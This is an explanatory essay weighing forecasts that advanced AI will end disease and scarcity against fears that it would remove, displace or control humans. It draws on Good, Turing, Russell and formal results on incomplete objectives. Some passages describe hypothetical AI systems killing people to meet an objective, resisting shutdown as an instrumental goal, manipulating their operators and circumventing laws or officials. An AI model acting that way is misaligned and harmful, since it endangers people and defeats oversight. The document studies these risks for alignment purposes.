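# Advanced AI as the solver of humanity's problems, and the fear that it would treat humans as the problem

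## What is hoped for and what is feared

Many researchers and company heads expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cure diseases, secure the food supply and limit climate change. Many people, often the same ones, fear that a system able to do all this could also wipe out or rule humanity.

Both the hope and the fear rest on AI's ability to find solutions that people have missed. A chemist who asks an AI system for a new antibiotic wants a molecule that no chemist has thought of. But a system that searches options nobody has considered will also find options nobody has thought to forbid, and some of those could be very bad for people. Stuart Russell expressed both the hope and the fear in *The biggest event in human history* (2021), the opening lecture of a BBC series, when he said that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last".

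How much there is to hope or fear from advanced AI depends on how capable it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. Like a new colleague, it could draft a contract, learn unfamiliar accounting software and plan a conference. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including those in biology, engineering, law and persuasion. Chess programs already have that kind of lead over the world champion, but only at chess.

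Writers do not all define "AGI" and "superintelligence" the same way. Cheng (2025), in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, summarises a lecture in which Russell says AGI must quickly learn to match or beat a human at any task in any environment. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, report that some people reserve "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. So two people who disagree about what "AGI" will bring may be thinking of different systems.

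### Three strengths of the hope

People who say that AI will "solve" disease or hunger can mean different things. The most modest claim is that AI speeds up research. Scientists keep doing what they do now, but they get through the literature faster and waste fewer experiments, and a hard disease might still take decades to cure. Even people who expect no upheaval accept this much. Amadori and colleagues describe a family of views on which AI takes over many human tasks and greatly accelerates science and economic growth, without remaking or ending civilisation.

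A bolder claim is that AI will solve specific problems within years, for example by curing Alzheimer's disease before today's patients die of it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made forecasts of this kind. This would take more than clever ideas, because a drug also has to pass trials in patients, and somebody has to make and deliver it.

The boldest claim is that AI will end scarcity and most disease. According to Cheng's summary, Russell suggested that AGI could multiply world economic output by ten just by raising everyone to today's highest living standards. It could also provide cheap individual healthcare and a brilliant tutor for every child. He compared the result to the film *Wall-E*, with machines running the essentials of civilisation while most people live reasonably desirable lives. He said all of this depends on people being able to design safe systems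 and control them.

Evidence for the modest claim does not support the bold ones. A program that cuts a laboratory's search for drug candidates from years to months has sped up research, but the end of most disease is still a long way off. The danger also grows unevenly from the modest claim to the bold ones. A narrow AI tool, built for one kind of task such as predicting the shapes of proteins, can speed up research without pursuing wide goals. It is hard to see how such a tool could come to treat people as an obstacle, though people could still misuse it, which is a different worry. Ending scarcity, however, seems to require systems that plan and act across the whole economy, and the fear is about those systems.

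### Objectives, and why intelligence may not correct them

An AI system's objective is what its makers build or train it to bring about, or the measure by which they score its results. A navigation app's objective, for example, is a short journey. Suppose a ministry judges a school only by its average exam mark. The school can raise that mark by teaching better or, more quickly, by sending its weakest pupils away. The ministry has given the school a misspecified objective, meaning that it omits something the ministry cares about, so that fulfilling it exactly does harm. Russell's example is King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold.

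An AI system is aligned when its goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. A gardener asked to clear a flower bed is aligned in this sense if he pulls up the weeds and leaves the roses without having to be told which to keep.

An AI clever enough to cure cancer would probably realise that its makers did not want the patients dead, but it would not necessarily care. A confidence trickster understands what his victim wants and uses that understanding to cheat him. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Some critics think that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Even if the thesis is true, it implies only that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible, and leaves open how likely anyone is to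 build one.

Bostrom also argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals, which are things an agent seeks because they help with something else. A woman who wants to open a bakery and a woman who wants to sail round the world might both start by saving money. Similarly, having more resources and staying switched on would help an AI with almost any project.

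### Four ways of becoming "the problem"

The fear that an AI would treat humans as the problem covers at least four different scenarios. They are easy to confuse, but people play a different role in the AI's reasoning in each.

In one version of the fear, an AI removes people because doing so fulfils its objective. A school does something similar on a small scale when it expels weak pupils to improve its results. Russell gives the example of an AI that deals with climate change by getting rid of the people who cause it. Such an AI reasons correctly and finds an easy solution to the problem as stated, but its makers stated the problem wrongly.

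People may instead obstruct the system, or use something that it needs. A company that builds a reservoir may flood a village even though nobody at the company has anything against the villagers. This conflict can arise even when the system's objective has nothing to do with people. Land, electricity and freedom from interruption are instrumental goals, useful for nearly any purpose, and people want the land and electricity too. The Singularity Institute, an early research organisation on the risks of AI, discussed this danger under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". AI systems could compete for the scarce resources that humans need to survive. Wording the objective more carefully helps less here than in the previous case, because so many different objectives lead to the same conflict.

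Another fear is that an AI would judge humans harmful. Conservationists who poison an island's rats to save its seabirds have decided that the harm the rats do to something people value justifies killing them. A system that gave great weight to animal suffering or to the survival of wild species might reach a similar verdict on humanity. It would be judging humanity as a whole by a standard that humanity fails, whereas the AI in the climate example removes people as a shortcut to completing a task it was set. The orthogonality thesis is of limited use to either side here, because it allows equally for a superintelligence that condemns people and one that cherishes them.

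An AI might also keep people alive but control them, for their own good or the planet's. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes an early example in its timeline of such ideas, Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. The machines in the story exist "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", so they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. A parent who never lets a grown daughter leave the house because the roads are dangerous reasons the same way. An AI protecting the planet might ration travel, meat or even births.

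Several of these could happen in one chain of events. If a system rations energy to protect the climate, some people will want to switch it off, and they will then be obstacles to that goal.

None of the four requires hatred or consciousness. The Singularity Institute regarded the "robot rebellion", in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. A spam filter classifies an email as harmful without feeling anything about it, and a system could rank a world without people above a world with them in the same way. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that if machines that cannot be conscious replaced humanity, their society might carry on in complex ways with "no one there to be interested".

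The outcomes that worry people most are classed as existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. After a plague that kills a tenth of the population, the survivors' grandchildren can rebuild, which is impossible after extinction or under permanent subjection. The definition therefore covers rule by Williamson's guardians, even though almost everybody survives it. It can also cover a loss of power without any attack. Amadori and colleagues include a feared path in which people gradually hand over economic, political and social functions to AI systems.

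### Turing and Good

Fear of machines is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", and he called for all of them to be destroyed. He saw no great benefit to weigh against the danger. The hope of such a benefit began with the people who built the first computers.

The British mathematician Alan Turing spoke about thinking machines on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes the talk from the surviving transcript. Douglas Hartree, an earlier speaker in the series, had quoted with approval the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order, but denied that they must know "what the consequences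 of these orders are going to be". If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. People may therefore give a machine orders that lead to a discovery or a disaster they did not foresee.

Turing went further in another broadcast that year, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Historians disagree about how far he was joking. He did not predict that the machines would kill anyone, and he said little about what they might do for people.

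*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture for IBM, expresses both the hope and the fear. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, imagined a machine able to design a better machine. After that, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This is an early statement of the alignment problem.

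*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defines this as a machine that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument for the explosion assumes, but does not show, that the machines would get better at design at least as fast as further improvements get harder.

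Good's sentence about the last invention adds the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is odd because he expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that later writers nearly always leave out both the proviso and the opening line about survival. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) keep the idea in *Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that a controlled explosion would benefit humanity enormously and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value.

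Good grew less sure that people could meet the condition. Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. In 1970 Good answered that it was "not as simple as that", because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 to accept an award from a society of computer engineers, though nobody read it out at the ceremony. Writing in the third person, Good quoted his old opening line and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He still expected the machines to be as capable as he had before, but he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop them from taking over.

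## The case that AI would end disease, hunger and climate damage

Good expected people to hand the problems of science and technology to very intelligent machines. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tries to predict which problems such machines would solve and how quickly. He has worked in biology and neuroscience, and runs a company that sells AI. He says he had written little about AI's benefits before, partly because AI companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists. He calls his predictions guesses, though he hopes they are educated ones.

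Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, programming and engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, so it can order chemicals, direct a laboratory robot or tell people which experiment to run. It can work on one task for weeks, asking questions when it needs to. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could exist as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

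### Returns to intelligence

Amodei finds it implausible that such a system would solve every scientific problem within days, as some people think, because somebody would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that extra intelligence would add very little, which other people expect because missing data and social obstacles already hold progress back. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

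Amodei borrows the idea from economics that if an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. He suggests similarly asking how much faster people or machines would solve a problem if they applied more or better thinking to it. These returns to intelligence are high for a mathematical proof and low for growing an oak tree. Amodei lists five limiting factors, meaning things other than intelligence that hold progress back.

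One limiting factor is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to divide, and a scientist who wants to know how a drug affects old mice has to wait for the mice to age. Many experiments also have to be done one after another because each builds on the last. Another limiting factor is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

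Some systems are also too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend useful prediction by only about ten days. Humans impose constraints too, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks, for example, that regulation and misplaced fear have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power. Finally, AI cannot overcome physical limits such as the speed of light, however intelligent it is.

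Most of these obstacles can weaken with time. Clever biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or help to reform the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects factors other than intelligence to limit progress severely at first, but less over time as AI finds more ways around them. For the same reason, he expects less than Good did from machines that design better machines. He thinks powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, but that other limits will determine how fast science moves.

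This is a useful way to sort problems, but to get numbers, Amodei has to estimate how much of a particular field's work is thinking and how much is waiting.

### Why biology might go ten times faster

Biology looks like a poor place to start, because experiments are slow, the data are messy and the human body is extremely complicated. Many biologists object that AI can analyse their data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of the wrong kind of AI, and that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has robots or people run them, and invents new methods of measurement.

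His central claim is that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. They are usually tools or techniques that many other scientists can use, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and the mRNA technology behind some COVID vaccines. If a shortage of talent is the main thing holding up such discoveries, millions of virtual biologists should help a great deal.

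Amodei gives several reasons to think that a lack of talent limits discovery. A small number of researchers make most of the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists found CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money alone cannot explain them. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

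The history of CRISPR is evidence that a valuable clue can lie unused for decades. It is weaker evidence about how many such clues remain unused, because people forget the thousands that led nowhere. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may also have been helped by the money and good students that their first success brought them. Amodei's other evidence is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than physicists had managed in decades of modelling. He admits it is a narrow tool in a narrow field.

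Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". His estimate assumes that progress as a whole would speed up as much as the discoveries do. If half of progress came from the major discoveries and the rest carried on at today's pace, ten times as many discoveries would make biology only about five and a half times faster. Amodei expects the full tenfold increase because he thinks the rest of medicine mostly follows from the discoveries. The virtual biologists he describes would also speed up the routine work.

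He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one. The average pace would be no faster, but some experiments can't start until others finish. A treatment that needs four rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the last, can't be finished in a year. In ten years, though, a large number of AI scientists could finish thousands of such treatments in parallel.

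### Clinical trials

Even a drug that is invented quickly has to go through trials in patients, which usually take years. Amodei thinks trials are too slow, and he blames some of the delay on bureaucracy but much of it on the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug prolongs life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to find out whether it is worth taking.

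Drugs with large effects need smaller trials. Suppose half the patients with some disease survive without treatment. To show that a drug raises survival to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards. If the drug raises survival to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Regulators also approve very effective drugs sooner. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. If each drug takes about a year and needs only a few attempts, and researchers test many at once, trials need not prevent a transformation of medicine within a decade.

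The statistics are right, but they apply only to detecting a drug's benefit. If a drug kills one patient in a thousand, a trial with 20 patients will almost certainly not detect it. A large effect also does not make a slow disease develop faster. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing and hopes for biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that would show early whether a treatment was working. His answer also depends on AI finding very effective drugs, and the evidence for that is the same argument about discoveries.

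### What Amodei predicts

Amodei says that his list of predictions follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in the details.

| Problem | What he expects | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Hospital strains that evolve resistance quickly |
| Cancer | Falls of 95% or more in both cases and deaths | Some rare, difficult cancers |
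| Genetic disease | Prevention through embryo screening, and cures for most living patients | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions that come from the structure of the brain |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Uncertainty, because nobody will have had time to live that long |

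Amodei's 95% figure for cancer goes beyond the trend he uses to support it. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he infers that medicine is on course to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. But at 2% a year, death rates fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. So a century of progress at that rate, compressed into a decade, would not be enough. Cancer research would have to do better than it has so far, perhaps with the drugs Amodei hopes for that destroy tumours at a very early stage.

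Amodei also says that a lifespan of 150 would be "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from saving children, as he acknowledges, and helping 80-year-olds to reach 150 is a different problem. The trend has also slowed. In *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, an extract from his 2024 book, Kurzweil notes that American life expectancy rose by ten years between 1880 and 1900 but only two between 1980 and 2000. Amodei's better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, although many treatments that work in rats fail in people.

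### Food, climate and institutions

Amodei gives hunger and climate change only a few sentences each, in the part of the essay about poverty. He points out that better fertilisers, pesticides and machinery greatly raised harvests in the twentieth century and saved millions of people from hunger. He thinks AI could improve crops further and make supply chains more efficient, bringing about a second Green Revolution like the one that spread high-yielding crops through poor countries from the 1960s. He gives no figure for harvests and does not say that hunger would end.

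On climate, he expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. These improvements would make limiting climate change much cheaper and less disruptive, which would remove many objections to it. He does not say how much warming they would prevent. Even after solar power became cheaper, a government could still protect its coal mines to keep the miners' votes.

Amodei is less confident where success depends on institutions. An inventor can often work around missing data, but an economic adviser faces corruption, weak governments and people who distrust good advice. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and does not think governments should let it try. Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is that poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, twice as fast as several East Asian economies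 grew in the late twentieth century, but he says this will not happen by default.

Amodei is more hopeful about delivering medicine, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. The right invention can make weak institutions matter less. For example, a health service would have to give a lasting malaria vaccine only once, instead of treating patients every time they catch the disease. He sees no comparable advantage for peace and democracy, because AI can help a dictator with propaganda and surveillance as easily as it helps anyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, because they move so slowly.

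### Hassabis, Altman and Kurzweil

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. His business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he believes the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. In his own post about that interview, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, he wrote more cautiously that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease", and gave no date.

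His most specific promises concern drug design. He told CBS that AI might cut the time it takes from years to months or even weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he believed computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". His company Isomorphic Labs then had cancer drugs in preclinical tests and hoped to begin trials in patients by the end of the year, though faster design would not shorten those trials.

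In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. He was sure that AI would help with climate and energy, and said he would worry much more about such problems if AI were not on the way. He also suggested that if a new drug cost a few million dollars to develop instead of billions, a company could earn its profits from diseases of rich countries and develop drugs for those of poor countries as charity.

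In his note *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis predicts that AGI will have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He expects it to speed up drug discovery and help develop clean energy and new materials. He says resources could even stop limiting human progress. But he sets no date for the end of any disease, and much of the note is about how to test dangerous AI models before companies release them.

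Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, promises general abundance more than particular cures. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he writes that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He says AI might do ten years of research in a year, or even a month. Altman says the fundamental limits on progress have long been ideas and the energy to carry them out, whereas Amodei lists five obstacles that intelligence cannot simply remove. Altman's forecast is therefore bolder, but he says little about how anyone would get through slow experiments or trials.

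Altman also suggested in September 2025 that, with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might make advanced cancer treatment possible (Panchutantra, 2025, *Sam Altman says AI could one day cure cancer*). Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A website lists a CNN interview from May 2026 under the title *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), but that headline may be stronger than what he said.

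The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been making dated predictions the longest, and his are the most precise. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in his 2005 book that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would merge around 2045. In his 2024 book, he expects AI and biotechnology to start defeating diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's in the 2020s, and digital simulations to start replacing human trials by the end of the decade. Medical nanorobots, tiny machines that repair individual cells, would follow in the 2030s. In an extract published in Fortune, he also predicts that by around 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year.

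Kurzweil reasons that medicine is turning into an information technology and will improve exponentially, as computers have. His best example is the cost of reading a human genome, which fell from about $50 million in 2003 to as little as $399 in 2023. But health did not improve comparably when the cost of this one important tool fell more than 100,000-fold. His record on ageing is not encouraging either. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay, reports that in 2009 Kurzweil expected technology to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

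By the summer of 2026 some of these people had become impatient with promises, including their own. Hassabis said at Stanford that the industry had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer". In an August post quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei wrote that most people think it deceptive to say AI will cure cancer. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet kept their big promises. He also saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026).

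### The assumption that AI is aligned

Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right with AI, including alignment. That assumption matters most when he discusses constraints from humans. He says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to make faster progress, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He says the law on clinical trials is one of the things that slow medicine down. An aligned system would obey that law and suggest improvements to it. An equally clever system that cared only about the speed of research would have a reason to get around the law or the officials who enforce it, and high returns to intelligence would make it better at doing so.

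Amodei's argument does not answer the fear that AI would treat humans as the problem, and he does not claim that it does. He writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally good future. His companion essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, addresses those risks. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman also proposes solving the alignment problem first, and only then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Hassabis says that the benefits depend on building AGI responsibly, with safeguards strong enough to control systems that improve themselves.

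A narrow AI tool would need much less of this caution, but Amodei insists that he means more than a tool for analysing data. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that, if he could have chosen, he would have developed AGI in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. In the meantime, researchers would have used specialised systems like AlphaFold to work on curing diseases. He thinks commercial competition ended that possibility after chatbots arrived.

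## An AI that solves a problem by removing people

Amodei's predictions assume an AI that would not harm people to reach its goal sooner. Russell's climate example drops that assumption. In *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, Wells quotes a version Russell gave on BBC radio. People ask a very intelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration, and the system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". If its makers forbid it to kill anyone, it might persuade people to have fewer children until nobody is left.

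Russell told another story of this kind in his 2021 BBC lectures. A future climate summit asks an AI to make the oceans less acidic. The delegates know that careless wishes are dangerous, so they insist that the by-products must not be toxic and that no fish may be harmed. The AI invents a catalyst that works quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates. In reality, losing a quarter would not suffocate everyone, since people in Mexico City already breathe about a quarter less oxygen than people at sea level. Losing two thirds would leave the air at sea level with about as little oxygen as the air on top of Everest.

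In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines an AI that has to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. It gives everybody tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once, avoiding the slow clinical trials that Amodei worried would hold medicine back.

The AI aims to get rid of people only in the climate example. In the cancer example it needs the patients alive, at least until the trials end, and in the ocean example the deaths are a side effect.

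### What an objective leaves out

Russell gave a general explanation in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a courier company tells a routing program to minimise delivery times and does not mention fuel. If driving at top speed saves one second and burns an extra tank of petrol, the program will choose top speed, because its objective includes time but not petrol. An optimiser will change anything its objective omits if doing so helps even slightly, although people tend to assume that a machine will leave alone whatever they did not mention.

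*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI objectives to contracts because neither can cover every case. A builder whose contract does not mention the neighbour's wall still knows not to take bricks from it, and a court would make him pay if he did. An AI system has such norms and penalties to guide it only if somebody supplies them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this idea as a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several things but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so eventually the robot can increase one thing only by reducing another. As long as something the objective omits is above its lowest possible level, the robot can reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score. If the robot ever reaches a stable state, everything the objective omits will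 be at its minimum.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers tell the program to maximise only revenue and engagement. At first the total rises, and if all four scores reach 5, it is 20, the highest possible. Anyone who judged the program at that stage would call it a success. But the program continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two scores are zero, which leaves a total of about 14, lower than at the start.

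The loss in this example is small because no score falls below zero. The theorem covers cases where something omitted from the objective can get much worse. In such cases, a robot that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level. This happens whichever items the objective includes, as long as something is missing, and whichever method of optimising the robot uses.

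The proof holds only if more of each thing is always better for the person, and pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. At least one thing left out of the objective must also be able to decrease a great deal. The objective must never change, and the robot must pursue it to the limit. A real system might stop long before that because it runs out of time or its owner is satisfied, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not prove how soon the harm would begin.

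The paper proposes two ways to handle an incomplete objective. The robot could leave everything its objective omits unchanged, but it would then need to know a long list of things that nobody wrote down. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective to cover whatever they currently care about most. In the model, this works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from revising the objective.

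In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when a bad objective leads to catastrophe. They note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, have been harmless. They study fixed objectives that reward results, however the system achieves them. People need such objectives if they want AI to cure cancer when they don't know how to do it themselves. In their model, the danger comes from competence. A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

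Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must list in case most are unattainable. They think this could come to millions of terabytes, which nobody could supply.

But the limit depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose pursuing an arbitrary goal would score 0.01 on their scale, safety requires 0.5, and the system could bring about any particular outcome only one time in a billion. Their formula then gives a limit of about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Companies train language models on far more text than that, although most of it is not about what people want.

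The main theorem also assumes that the system can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. In reality, a system that learns that people dislike dying in floods can guess that they also dislike dying in fires. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and they expect their conclusion to still hold, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

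### Population as one of four levers

The climate example is persuasive partly because people really do cause the emissions. The Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya expressed emissions as a product of four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

In round figures for the mid-2020s, the factors are as follows.

| Factor | World value |
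|---|---|
| Population | 8.2 billion |
| Income per person | $21,000 a year, adjusted for differences in prices |
| Energy per dollar of income | 3.5 megajoules |
| Carbon dioxide per megajoule | 63 grams |

Multiplied together, these come to about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly what people emit from fossil fuels and industry. Clearing forests adds more.

Halving any of the four factors in this formula, including population, halves emissions if the other three stay the same. The most attractive one to reduce is carbon dioxide per unit of energy, because clean power could bring it close to zero while everyone stayed alive and grew richer. Anyone who cares about people would prefer this to reducing the population. But a system whose only objective is to reduce carbon dioxide would score a world without coal and a world without people equally, and would choose whichever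 was faster or easier to reach.

Persuading people to have fewer children would be slow. A little over 60 million people die each year, so even if all births stopped tomorrow, the population would fall by only about 8% in ten years. A system that needed quick results would do better to replace power stations. Killing people would be faster, but whether it would be easier than building solar farms, as Russell's example assumes, depends on how powerful the system is and how well people could resist.

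### Would removing people work?

Kaya's formula gives emissions per year, but the system in Russell's example has to restore an earlier concentration of carbon dioxide. The air contained about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and about 425 in 2025. The difference is about 1,100 billion tonnes, or nearly thirty years of emissions at the present rate. Eliminating people would not immediately remove this excess.

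The oceans and plants would absorb some of the carbon dioxide, quickly at first and then more slowly. In a 2009 review of carbon cycle models, David Archer and colleagues estimated that 20 to 35% of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air after the oceans have taken up their share, which takes two to twenty centuries. People have emitted roughly 2,600 billion tonnes since 1850. If a fifth of that remained, the concentration would be about 350 parts per million instead of the preindustrial 280.

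Forests would also grow back on abandoned farmland, as they have before on a smaller scale. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people had died in the Americas by 1600, after Europeans arrived, and that the plants that took over their fields lowered carbon dioxide in the air by about 3.5 parts per million. There is far more farmland now, so the effect would be larger, but forests need many decades to grow.

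A competent system would therefore need to take carbon dioxide out of the air, whatever it did about people. Machines that do this use very roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, removing 1,100 billion tonnes would take as much energy as the world now uses in thirteen years. The true total would be higher, because the oceans would release carbon dioxide as the concentration in the air fell. Until robots could do all the work, the system would also need people to build the machines and keep the power stations running.

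So removing people is a poor solution to the problem as Russell states it, though it would completely achieve the objective of ending emissions from human activity. The system would still be unsafe, because its objective gives no weight to anyone's life. People would matter to it mainly because they could switch it off, or because they use land and energy that it could use to remove carbon.

### The objection that it would understand

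Many people first react to Russell's example by thinking that no system could be so clever and so stupid at once. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the fear requires an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but foolish enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell attributes a similar objection to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks a program able to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the problems it was causing.

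Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues that such systems would have destructive drives only if people built them in. Russell answers that a drive such as self-preservation could arise anyway, as an instrumental goal.

The objection about understanding has grown stronger since 2019. If someone asks a present-day chatbot how to restore preindustrial levels of carbon dioxide, it will talk about clean energy and forests. It can also explain why killing everyone would not count as success, even though the request didn't rule that out. It has learned what such requests normally mean from a huge amount of human writing. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would approve of, and that people should therefore worry less about how hard it is to tell a machine what they value.

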